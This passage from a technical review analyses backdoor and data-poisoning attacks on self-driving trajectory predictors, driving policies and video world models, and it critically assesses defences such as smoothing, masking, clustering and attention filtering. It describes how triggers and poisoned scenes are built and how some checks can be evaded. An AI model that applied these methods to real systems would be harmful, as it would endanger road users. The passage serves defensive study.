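Pourkeshavarz and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the realism of the bent roads. Another possible reason is that clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, so a gradient of (30, 40) clipped to (3, 4) still points the same way. Gradient matching depends on direction, so only the noise interferes with it. Enough noise to hide the direction would probably also hide much of what the model learns from clean scenes.

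The paper reports no results for a clean model trained with the same clipping and noise, so the drop in tCA could come from the defence itself rather than its interaction with the poison.

### Smoothing the recorded paths

Smoothing replaces each recorded position with an average of that position and those around it. It is meant to remove the small irregularities that an optimised path often contains. Suppose a car's sideways positions are 0, 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0 m. Averaging each of the middle three with its two neighbours gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 m, so the zigzag shrinks from 0.6 m to 0.2 m.

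In the smoothing test by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, the lane-bending attack on HiVT still worked but was no longer hidden. The model's error on clean data was nearly three times the expected value, which would lead a developer to look for a fault.

Smoothing raises the backdoored HiVT's ADE on clean scenes from 0.75 m to 2.18 m, but raises a clean model's only from 0.66 m to 0.78 m. The paper does not explain why smoothing does so much more harm to the poisoned model. If the difference is real, a developer could check for signs of poisoning by training a model with and without smoothing and comparing the two errors. However, the result comes from one victim model and one surrogate, so someone would have to replicate it before relying on it.

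The team also ran the smoothing test without bending the lanes. The attack's success rate fell from 88.4% to 64.1%, which they take as proof that the bent lanes protect the attack. Without the bent lanes, the backdoored model's ADE was 2.41 m on clean scenes and 2.61 m with the trigger. The model therefore made large errors even without the trigger, which added only 20 cm.

Messaoud and colleagues did not test smoothing in 2023, and it is unlikely to work against their braking trigger. A car that brakes steadily from 10 m/s to a stop in 2 seconds is at 0, 4.4, 7.5, 9.4 and 10 m at half-second intervals. Averaging each position with its two neighbours moves the middle three to about 4.0, 7.1 and 9.0 m. All three shift back by the same 0.4 m, so the distances between them, and hence the braking, are unchanged. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* reports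 that smoothing and clipping with noise were also insufficient defences for driving policies.

### Hiding information during training

A developer can also hide part of each scene during training, so that the model relies less on any single detail. Messaoud and colleagues tried this with Autobot in three ways. They kept only each vehicle's last position, hid a random half of the past positions, or removed each vehicle other than the target with 75% probability.

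The table shows how much each method raised the ADE. The second column gives the increase for a model trained on clean data. The other two give the increase in distance between the triggered forecast and the implanted response, where a larger increase is better for the defender.

| What training hides | Error of a clean model | Distance from response, 10% poisoned | Distance from response, 30% poisoned |
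|---|---|---|---|
| All but the last position | +2 cm | +2 m | +30 cm |
| Half of the past positions | +50 cm | +50 cm | +10 cm |
| 75% of other vehicles | +10 cm | about +4 m | +80 cm |

Messaoud and colleagues conclude that masking does not remove the threat, because the model still learns the backdoor when the attacker poisons more data. This is correct, but masking works better at 10% poisoning than their conclusion implies. With three quarters of the other vehicles masked, the triggered forecast is 7.5 m from the braking response the attacker wants, compared with roughly 3.5 m without masking and about 8.5 m for a model trained on clean data. Masking therefore cancels about four fifths of the attack's effect on the forecast, while increasing ordinary error by 10 cm.

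The likely reason is that masking often removes the trigger vehicle. At a 10% poisoning rate, the trigger appears with the braking response in only 2.5% of training scenes. In another 7.5%, the target vehicle brakes but the trigger is masked out. At 30%, the trigger remains visible in 7.5% of scenes, more than in the unmasked attack at a 5% poisoning rate, and the model learns it again.

If this explanation is right, masking should work well against an attacker who poisons only 5% of scenes, since the trigger would then appear in 1.25% of them. Messaoud and colleagues give no masking result for 5%, although they use that rate to show how little poison the attack needs. An attacker who expected masking could compensate by poisoning four times as many scenes, but someone would then be more likely to find one.

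Keeping only each vehicle's last position is a less useful defence, even though it hides the braking completely. The trigger vehicle is still behind the target in every poisoned scene, so the model can learn that position instead of the braking. At 30% poisoning, it learns the position almost as well as it learned the full manoeuvre. Any car in that position can then activate the backdoor.

### How many scenes a person has to inspect

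A developer who suspects poisoning can inspect a random sample of the training scenes. If a share p of all scenes is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n scenes contains no poisoned ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 90, this is 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%, so the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned scene.

Messaoud and colleagues tried to reduce the inspector's work by applying k-means clustering to the recorded futures in a partly poisoned set of 9,041 scenes. (They call this the validation set, but in the official split the test set has 9,041 scenes.) Braking responses should fall into one group and right-hand curves into another, so the inspector could look at a few scenes from each.

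They calculated how many scenes an inspector would need to check in each group from its share of poisoned scenes. In a group that is half poisoned, seven scenes are enough, because the chance that all seven are clean is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. In a group that is more than 90% poisoned, two are enough. The total across all groups was fewer than 200 scenes, even at a 5% poisoning rate. In January 2024, they called clustering a promising aid to manual inspection.

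But fewer than 200 is a poor result if the actual number is above 90. Messaoud and colleagues changed their minds in the version for a Swiss conference in May 2024, whose abstract states that off-road detection, masking and clustering did no better than inspecting random scenes. The paper has no section on defences and no data to support this claim, and its conclusion still recommends clustering in the words of the earlier version. They presumably updated the abstract but forgot to update the conclusion.

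The calculation also assumes that the inspector knows how much poison each group contains. A real inspector does not know this, so cannot decide to stop after seven scenes in one group and two in another. Messaoud and colleagues do not explain how they counted groups without any poison, where an inspector would never find a poisoned scene.

To compare clustering with random choice, suppose clustering produces ten groups of equal size, all the poisoned scenes fall into one of them, and the inspector looks at the same number of scenes in each. If 5% of the data is poisoned, half of that group is poisoned, so the inspector needs seven scenes from each group, or 70 in all. The table repeats the calculation for a 1% poisoning rate and for an inspector who recognises only one poisoned scene in five.

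| Share of data poisoned | Poisoned scenes the inspector recognises | Random scenes needed | Scenes needed with ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 90 | 70 |
| 5% | One in five | 459 | 440 |
| 1% | All | 459 | 440 |
| 1% | One in five | 2,301 | 2,280 |

Even with all the poison in one group, clustering saves only about 20 scenes each time, and it would save fewer if the poisoned scenes were spread over several groups. Checking every group equally is much the same as sampling at random unless poison makes up a large part of its group. Clustering would help more if the poisoned scenes formed a small group of their own, but a braking car travels only a short distance, so they will probably share a group with scenes of cars that were driving slowly anyway.

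Detection depends as much on the inspector's skill as on the method. Messaoud and colleagues assume that a person can recognise a malicious scene. That may be reasonable for a car that curves off the road, but most people would not see two cars braking one behind the other as an attack. No one has measured how many poisoned scenes a trained inspector would recognise, so the figure of one in five is a guess.

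False alarms add to the problem at low poisoning rates. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and the inspector wrongly suspects 2% of clean scenes, checking 459 random scenes will produce, on average, about nine false alarms and at most five correct detections. The developer then has to work out which is which, perhaps by going back to the camera images.

After finding one poisoned scene, the developer still has to find the rest. Clustering helps with this and random inspection doesn't, because one confirmed scene shows which group to search. Deleting the whole group would be quicker but, in the example, would remove as many clean scenes as poisoned ones. If those clean scenes show the dataset's slow cars, the retrained model may forecast slow traffic badly.

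Nobody has tried clustering on the lane-bending attack. It might work better there if Pourkeshavarz and colleagues really used the same two values, 5.75 and 0.015, for every bend. The altered lanes would then all curve the same way, and a developer could search the maps for a shape that repeats in 5% of scenes. Bends that the attacker adjusted for each scene would be harder to find.

### Checking for vehicles off the road

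Road maps offer another way to narrow the search. Messaoud and colleagues measured the share of recorded futures that leave the road. The curve response raises this share from 5% to as much as 17%, but the braking response lowers it to 4% at a 10% poisoning rate and 3% at 30%, probably because a car that stops early is less likely to reach the edge of the mapped road. A drop of one or two percentage points would be hard to notice without a clean copy of the dataset, and an inspector could not use it to pick out scenes to check.

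For the curve response, however, the check should find poisoned scenes much faster than random inspection. If about 45% of the altered curves leave the road at a 5% poisoning rate, as they do at 30%, then 7% of all futures leave the road and about a third of those are poisoned. An inspector would need to look at 12 off-road scenes for a 99% chance of including a poisoned one, compared with 90 random scenes.

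This seems to contradict the abstract of the May 2024 version. Messaoud and colleagues may have meant that no method beats random inspection for every response. That would be true, because screening for off-road futures would do worse than random inspection when the response is braking. They may also have new results that they did not publish there.

An attacker can easily avoid the check by discarding every scene in which the false future leaves the road, which would still leave more than half of the curves. The lane-bending attack's clean-label requirement already includes such a test, so an off-road check should not flag its scenes.

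### Looking inside the network

Clean and poisoned scenes overlap in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' t-SNE plot of a network's internal vectors. An invented example shows how scenes could overlap in such a plot and still be easy to separate.

Suppose each scene's vector has 100 numbers. Ninety-nine reflect features such as speed and road shape and have a standard deviation of 3. The last averages 0 in clean scenes, with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises it by 6. Two clean scenes are then typically about 42.2 apart, and a clean scene and a poisoned one about 42.7. t-SNE arranges scenes by these distances, so a 1% difference would be too small to separate the groups, and they would overlap. But a defender who looked only at the last number and used a threshold of 3 would misclassify fewer than two scenes in a thousand.

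The defender still has to find the right number among the hundred. Spectral signatures would fail here because the other numbers vary more. Some detectors can therefore fail when a plot shows overlap, but the overlap doesn't prove that all of them fail.

Researchers who poisoned the data themselves can run a much better test. They know which scenes are poisoned, so they can train a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors for some scenes and check whether it can identify the poisoned ones among the rest. If it succeeds, a detector is at least possible, but if it does no better than guessing, a defender who doesn't know which scenes are poisoned has little hope of finding them. The test would have to use a model that has clearly learned the trigger, such as HiVT.

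### Removing the vehicle with the most attention

The defence in the 2025 journal article by Messaoud and colleagues works while the car is driving. If the predictor gives a nearby vehicle an unusually high attention weight when forecasting the target, a filter removes that vehicle so that it cannot affect the forecast.

The weights come from a formula called softmax. Each neighbour gets a score s from the comparison of its vector with the target's, and its weight is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all neighbours. With five neighbours whose scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the first four have weights of about 9% each and the fifth has 65%. A filter with a limit of 50% would remove the fifth vehicle. (The limit must depend on how many vehicles are present, because a single neighbour always has a weight of 100%.)

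Poisoned training can make the model rely heavily on the trigger vehicle, so a high attention weight on that vehicle is a plausible sign of a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some support, describing measurements on BERT, a language model that applies attention between the words of a text. In backdoored versions, the weights concentrate on the trigger words, while the pattern on clean text stays normal. The comparison is loose because a braking car looks different at every speed, unlike a trigger word, which is the same wherever it appears.

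The filter uses weights that an attention-based predictor already calculates, and it does not need a list of possible responses or a search for the trigger. Unlike an adapted version of STRIP, it would not require the self-driving car to repeat its forecasts with different traffic.

According to the article's abstract, the filter neutralises the triggers without reducing accuracy on clean data. The abstract also makes the weaker claim that the filter lowers the attack success rate at intersections, on roundabouts and on multi-lane roads. It gives no figures for the error on clean data or the remaining success rate, so it is unclear whether the filter stops nearly all attacks or only some.

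The claim about clean accuracy is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the filter is safe, because average error will stay almost the same even if a filter removes many vehicles. In the team's masking test, removing three quarters of the other vehicles during training raised the clean error by only 10 cm. Studies of unpoisoned predictors also found that most neighbours affect the forecast little and that many make it worse.

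A filter that removes vehicles with high weights may remove the few vehicles that matter to the prediction. Suppose the target vehicle is following a car that brakes to a stop. A well-trained predictor should give the braking car a high weight. If the filter removes that car, the model may forecast that the target will continue at full speed through it, and a self-driving car behind them both would brake too late.

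Such failures would barely change the average error. If the filter removed a vehicle that mattered in 1% of scenes and added 5 m to the error in each, the average would rise by 5 cm, or 1.4% of Autobot's usual 3.5 m. A better test would count how often the filter removes a road user that people have marked as relevant. Such labels exist for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, but they mark relevance to the self-driving car, not to every target vehicle.

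Limiting the filter to vehicles behind the target would avoid many such mistakes and could still stop the composite trigger. An attacker could respond by training the backdoor to falsely forecast a right-hand curve when a car brakes in front of the target.

Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of influence. The layer multiplies each vehicle's weight by its value vector, which contains the information that the vehicle contributes. If vehicle A has a weight of 70% and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.07. If vehicle B has a weight of 10% and a value of 5, it contributes 0.5. A filter based on weights would remove A, although B has about seven times as much effect. Later layers can change the vehicles' relative influence again.

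Research on language models has encountered a similar problem. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) looks for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that become abnormally similar when a trigger is present. Because similarity alone would also flag harmless heads, the method adds a gradient-based score that estimates how strongly each head affects the output. A filter for vehicles could similarly remove a suspicious vehicle, rerun the prediction and measure how far the forecast moves. This would require an extra forecast for each suspect and would still flag a car braking ahead, which has a genuine effect on the prediction.

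*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* gives direct evidence that predictors can misjudge the vehicles and people around them. It describes an attack on trained models in which small changes to the observed paths lead predictors to forecast collisions. A model that forecasts a collision between two road users has not made good use of their positions, so its weights may be a poor guide to which road users matter. The evidence about the weights is indirect because the attack tests only the forecasts.

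The filter cannot stop some backdoors. In the lane-bending attack, the target vehicle itself performs the trigger, and the predictor cannot forecast a vehicle that has been removed. A trigger spread over several vehicles, as in *IMPOSITION*, may also get past the filter, because three cars that each receive 30% of the attention would all stay below a 50% limit.

Setting the limit also requires clean data. Suppose 5% of a developer's scenes are poisoned, each contains a trigger vehicle, and all of these vehicles have higher weights than any vehicle in a clean scene, which is the easiest case for the filter. If the developer assumes that the data are clean and sets the limit to affect only the top 1% of scenes, four fifths of the trigger vehicles still fall below it.

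## From predictors to driving policies and world models, 2025 to 2026

Some self-driving systems have no separate trajectory predictor for an attacker to poison. In one design, a driving policy turns sensor readings directly into steering and throttle. In another, a world model generates the next moments of the scene, and a second network uses them to plan the car's path. Researchers planted backdoors in both designs in 2025 and 2026.

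*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* targets driving policies trained by offline reinforcement learning. These policies learn from a fixed set of recorded drives, with an action and a reward at every step, instead of by trial and error. The trigger is a joint manoeuvre by two cars, and it is meant to make the self-driving car suddenly turn left or stop.

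### Writing a manoeuvre as a formula

The two attacking cars have to reach the right places at the right times, and the attacker needs many examples of this for the training data. Designing each path by hand would take too long. The team therefore describes the trigger in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and when. Its operator F means "at some moment in this time window", and G means "throughout this time window". With a region of road R, these give three conditions:

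- Reach: F[t₁, t₂] (the car is in R), so the car must be in R at least once.
- Stay: G[t₁, t₂] (the car is in R), so the car must be in R the whole time.
- Avoid: G[t₁, t₂] not (the car is in R), so the car must never be in R.

A trigger in which two cars pass the self-driving car at once needs only Reach. Car A must reach a small square ahead on the left, and car B must reach a small square ahead on the right, each within its time window.

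Software then scores how well the two paths fit the formula. Usually, a car's score at one moment is its distance from the edge of the region, positive inside and negative outside. F takes the highest score in the window, G takes the lowest, and "and" takes the lower of the two cars' results. Here is an invented example with a window from 3 to 4 seconds.

| Time | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | −4 m | −9 m |
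| 3.5 s | −1 m | −6 m |
| 4 s | 0.4 m | −3 m |

Car A's result is 0.4 and car B's is −3, so the pair scores −3 and is not a trigger. For the pair to be a trigger, car B would have to start further ahead or drive faster.

The attacker generates the paths in a simulator instead of calculating them directly. Simple rule-based drivers control the attacking cars and can keep a lane, overtake or brake. If the score is zero or negative, the software randomly changes each car's starting position and speed and runs the scene again. It stops when it has enough scenes with positive scores. Unlike the lane-bending attack, this method needs no surrogate model.

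For each successful scene, the attacker records what the self-driving car senses and replaces its action with the left turn or the stop. The attacker also sets the reward to half of the highest final reward, a value chosen so that the policy would learn the link without overfitting to the poisoned drives.

### Near misses

To stop a single passing car from also setting off the backdoor, the team added near-miss scenes in which the self-driving car behaves correctly. The team treated scenes with a score above 0 as triggers and those below −15 as near misses, and left the scenes in between out of training.

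The threshold of −15 is a compromise. A scene just below 0 looks almost like the trigger but trains the model to take the opposite action, so including it weakens the backdoor. The team found that the attack was weaker with a threshold of −10, but the table comparing the two lists identical path deviations for −10 and −15, so some of its figures were probably copied.

The tests of accidental activation are easier than they look because the team replayed starting positions and speeds that had produced near-miss scenes, and the policy had already trained on such scenes with the correct action. The low failure rates therefore do not show how the policy reacts to scenes that score between −15 and 0, which are the most likely to activate the backdoor by accident in real traffic.

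It is also unclear whether a scene counts as a near miss when only one car passes. In the text, a scene needs only an overall score below −15, which it can reach if one car passes and the other stays far behind. In the pseudocode, every attacking car must score below −15, which excludes any scene in which one car completes its pass.

### Results on five policies

The team tested the attack in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on three maps of increasing difficulty. A run counts as a failure if the car does not reach its destination, so the failure rate includes runs where the car stops permanently without crashing.

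The abstract mentions five policies and six combinations of trigger and response, but no table covers all 30 pairings of policy and combination. The team tested the six combinations on one policy, COptiDICE, with 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives the range of failure rates across the three maps.

| Trigger | Left turn | Sudden stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass at once, one on each side | 100% | 100% |
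| One car passes while another overtakes | 89–100% | 70–85% |
| One car brakes ahead on the left while another overtakes | 56–90% | 53–81% |

A clean COptiDICE policy fails in 0% to 23% of runs. Figures for individual maps are less certain because the medium and hard maps appear to be swapped in some tables. The attack weakens as the two cars need to coordinate more. In a separate test, it also weakened as the number of attacking cars increased at the same poisoning rate.

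The next table shows how often each backdoored policy fails without and with the trigger. For the first three, the trigger is two cars passing at once and the response is the left turn. The study does not specify which trigger and response were used for the last two.

| Policy | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
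| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| BC-safe | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| CDT | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

BC stands for behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. The attack did not work against BC on the hard map, where the policy fails slightly less often with the trigger than without. The team nevertheless writes that the attack succeeded on all of the first three policies.

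BC-safe copies only drives with a low safety cost, but the attack succeeds against it on every map. The team explains that the filter keeps the poisoned drives because their safety costs are low. The filter may even help the attacker by removing clean drives. If 10 of 100 drives are poisoned and the filter removes half of the 90 clean ones, the poisoned share rises from 10% to 18%.

The team doesn't report failure rates for clean policies surrounded by the trigger cars, so the difficult traffic itself might have caused some failures. The policies failed in at most 13% of the near-miss runs, which is some evidence against this explanation.

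### A manoeuvre or a snapshot

The policies may have learned something simpler than a manoeuvre. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* defines a policy as a function of the current state. In MetaDrive, that state is a list of 259 numbers, which describe the car's own motion, its route and its distances to surrounding vehicles. It does not include the other vehicles' speeds or earlier positions. A policy that receives only this list can detect that two cars are ahead of it on either side, but not that they have just passed. (CDT may be an exception, because models of its type normally read a sequence of past states.)

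This would explain why the team could not restrict the trigger to cars passing at 60 mph. The distances at one moment can be the same at 25 mph and at 80 mph, so the policy cannot distinguish near-miss scenes at other speeds from the trigger. Accidental activation would also be more common, because two cars can be in those positions without having passed anyone.

A trajectory predictor receives several past positions of each car, so it could learn to tell these speeds apart. Near-miss training might therefore make a backdoor more precise in a predictor than in these policies, but the 2023 attacks on predictors did not use this training.

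### Smoothing and private training

The team tested smoothing and differentially private training as defences against the trigger that uses two passing cars. Differentially private training clips gradients and adds noise, as in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' test on predictors.

With private training, the failure rate stayed at 100% for both responses on all three maps. The team suggests that the poisoned drives do not produce unusually large gradients. The amount of poison may also matter, because the noise is meant to hide patterns that occur in only a few examples, and 10% of the data here contains the trigger.

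Smoothing did not reduce the failure rate for the left turn either, but it cut the rate for the sudden stop from 100% to between 21% and 31%, close to that of a clean policy. The car's average reward on the easy map rose from 35 to 319, compared with 388 for a clean policy. The team concludes that existing defences are insufficient, which is fair for the left turn but too harsh for the stop.

In the tests on predictors, smoothing changed the recorded paths of vehicles. Here the team smoothed the self-driving car's own recorded actions, which weakened the response but left the trigger unchanged. A three-step average turns a full brake command lasting one step into a one-third command lasting three. A command lasting ten steps keeps its full strength for eight of them. If the poisoned stops were short, an attacker might defeat the smoothing by recording longer ones. The study does not give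 the length of the stops or report how smoothing affects ordinary driving.

### A rider who disappears from the forecast

*BadDreamer* (June 2026) attacks a system that forecasts camera images instead of coordinates. The world model, VaViM, receives four frames from the front camera and generates the next four. A second network, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal vectors.

The attacker adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the four past frames of some training clips and leaves the four future frames unchanged. The future frames look normal on their own because they are real recordings of the road without the rider. VaViM learns from these clips to forecast a clear road when such a rider approaches. The attacker does not change the paths from which VaVAM learns to plan.

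The team fine-tuned VaViM on nuScenes clips at reported poisoning rates of 2.5% and 5%. The actual rates were slightly higher, because the counts of poisoned clips match 2.5% and 5% of the training and validation clips combined. The higher count, 1,707, is about 6% of the 28,130 training clips. The table shows the results for test clips with the rider in all four past frames.

| Training data | Rider missing from all four generated frames | Planned path continues forward | Both |
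|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The team says VaVAM plans to drive on because the rider is missing from the forecast, but the results at 2.5% poisoning do not fit this explanation well. The planned path continued forward in 83.8% of clips, and the rider also disappeared in 70.0%, which leaves 13.8% where the path continued forward with the rider still visible. The generated frames still showed the rider in 13.8% of all clips, so the car planned to drive on in every one of those, but in only 81% of the clips where the rider disappeared.

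VaViM's internal vectors may have failed to represent the rider even when its images still showed the rider, in which case the explanation would still hold. Training VaVAM on top of a poisoned VaViM may also have changed VaVAM's planning in some other way. The paper does not state how many clips the percentages are based on. An appendix lists 28 validation clips with the trigger at the 5% setting, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%. Nearly all the percentages in the table would fit a set of 80 clips, in which case the rider stayed visible in only 11 of them.

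Riders who only resemble the trigger also activate the backdoor. With 5% poisoning, the rider disappeared and the car planned to drive on in 24.6% of clips with a rider in blue and 31.4% of clips with a yellow bicycle. Near-miss training might reduce these rates, but the team did not try it.

"Transferable" in the paper's title means that the poison in the world model affects the action module attached to it. The team did not test any defences or whether the same poisoned clips would work on a different world model. The car never drove the planned paths, so the results include no collisions.

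Defenders could run an object tracker over all eight frames of each training clip and flag any clip in which a nearby road user vanishes between the fourth and fifth frames. This should flag the poisoned clips, but also clean ones in which a rider passes behind a van.

The trigger is dangerous to use, because someone has to ride towards a car that will not plan around them. Real delivery riders wearing yellow are more likely victims. Messaoud and colleagues required a trigger that does not endanger the attacker.

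### Poisoning without a manoeuvre

Two other studies attack related models without using the movement of road users as a trigger. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked world models that control simulated bodies and robot arms. A developer fine-tunes such a model on 5,000 recorded steps, each with a state, an action and the next state. The attacker changes the next state in up to 10% of these steps.

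Hu and colleagues first search for a slightly altered world model that leads the planner to choose bad actions. They then use gradient matching to find recordings that push ordinary training towards that model. Average reward fell by 4% to 25%, depending on the task. In two of the twelve tasks, random changes to the data did more damage than the optimised ones. The attacker knows the victim's weights in the main experiments.

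This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. A developer who tested the model could notice the larger drops in reward, but the altered data is harder to notice. On two tasks, a detector that adds up small prediction errors along each recording had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than guessing. Removing the steps with the largest errors during training made the damage worse, perhaps because it removed clean steps.

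Every state in a recording appears twice, as the result of one step and the start of the next, so changing only one copy creates a contradiction. In one variant, Hu and colleagues changed both copies and still lowered the reward on a walking task from 868 to 784. An attacker could do the same with overlapping nuScenes instances.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, poisoned a network that learns to play a car-racing game from recorded images and actions. They added a 3-by-3-pixel red square to 5% of the images in which the driver accelerates, or 2.31% of all the data. The network output the accelerate action for 96.5% of images with the square, compared with 30.8% without it. Its average score in normal play was 839 points, compared with 841 for a network trained on clean data.

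The recorded actions are all genuine, because the square appears only where the driver really accelerated. An attacker could try the same with a trajectory predictor by inserting a braking car only behind vehicles that really stopped. A reviewer who checked the recorded futures would find nothing false. None of the 2023 attacks on predictors works this way.

Kalra and colleagues also found that the timing of the trigger matters. Showing the square at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. When they showed it while the network was almost certain of a different action, such as turning in a sharp bend, the average fell to −4,732. An attacker who uses a manoeuvre as the trigger has less control over timing, since the manoeuvre takes seconds and depends on where the other cars are.

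### Forecast error and actual driving

| Target | Trigger | What the attacker alters | How researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory predictor | Movement of one or more vehicles | Recorded paths, and in one attack the lanes | Forecast error in metres |
| Offline driving policy | Joint movement of two cars | Surrounding traffic, and the self-driving car's actions and rewards | Share of simulated drives that fail |
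| Video world model | Oncoming rider in yellow | Past camera frames | Rider missing from the forecast, and the planned path |
| World model for control | None | Recorded next states | Reward in simulated tasks |
| Behaviour-cloning policy | Red square in the image | Camera images | Share of images that produce the chosen action, and game score |

The driving-policy study comes closest to showing harm on the road, because its backdoored policy controlled the cars, which usually failed to reach their destinations when the trigger appeared. The 2023 studies of predictors did not connect their backdoored models to a planner. The attack on the policy is also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to falsify records of the self-driving car's own actions, which an attack on a predictor can leave unchanged.

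*Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, sorts failures and attacks by the stage at which something first goes wrong, such as data, memory, prediction or planning. It puts both *BadDreamer* and the attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues in the data stage, because both depend on a false pairing of a past with a future. This description fits the threat model in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' paper but not the pseudocode.

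The survey requires a world model to predict the consequences of actions, so it does not count a standalone trajectory predictor as one. It classes results on predictors as "interface" evidence, meaning evidence about a neighbouring component that could pass errors on. It also distinguishes effects on a model's output, on plans, on behaviour and on systems in operation. On that scale, the backdoors in predictors reach only the model's output, *BadDreamer* reaches the plan, and the attack on driving policies reaches behaviour in a simulator.

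The survey also describes physical trials by Lou and colleagues, who placed objects near a parked vehicle so that laser-based perception gave a predictor a false history of the vehicle's motion. This changed the planner's response, although no car drove the resulting plan. The attack does not poison training data, but if objects by the road can create a false path, an attacker might be able to trigger a backdoored predictor without driving the manoeuvre.
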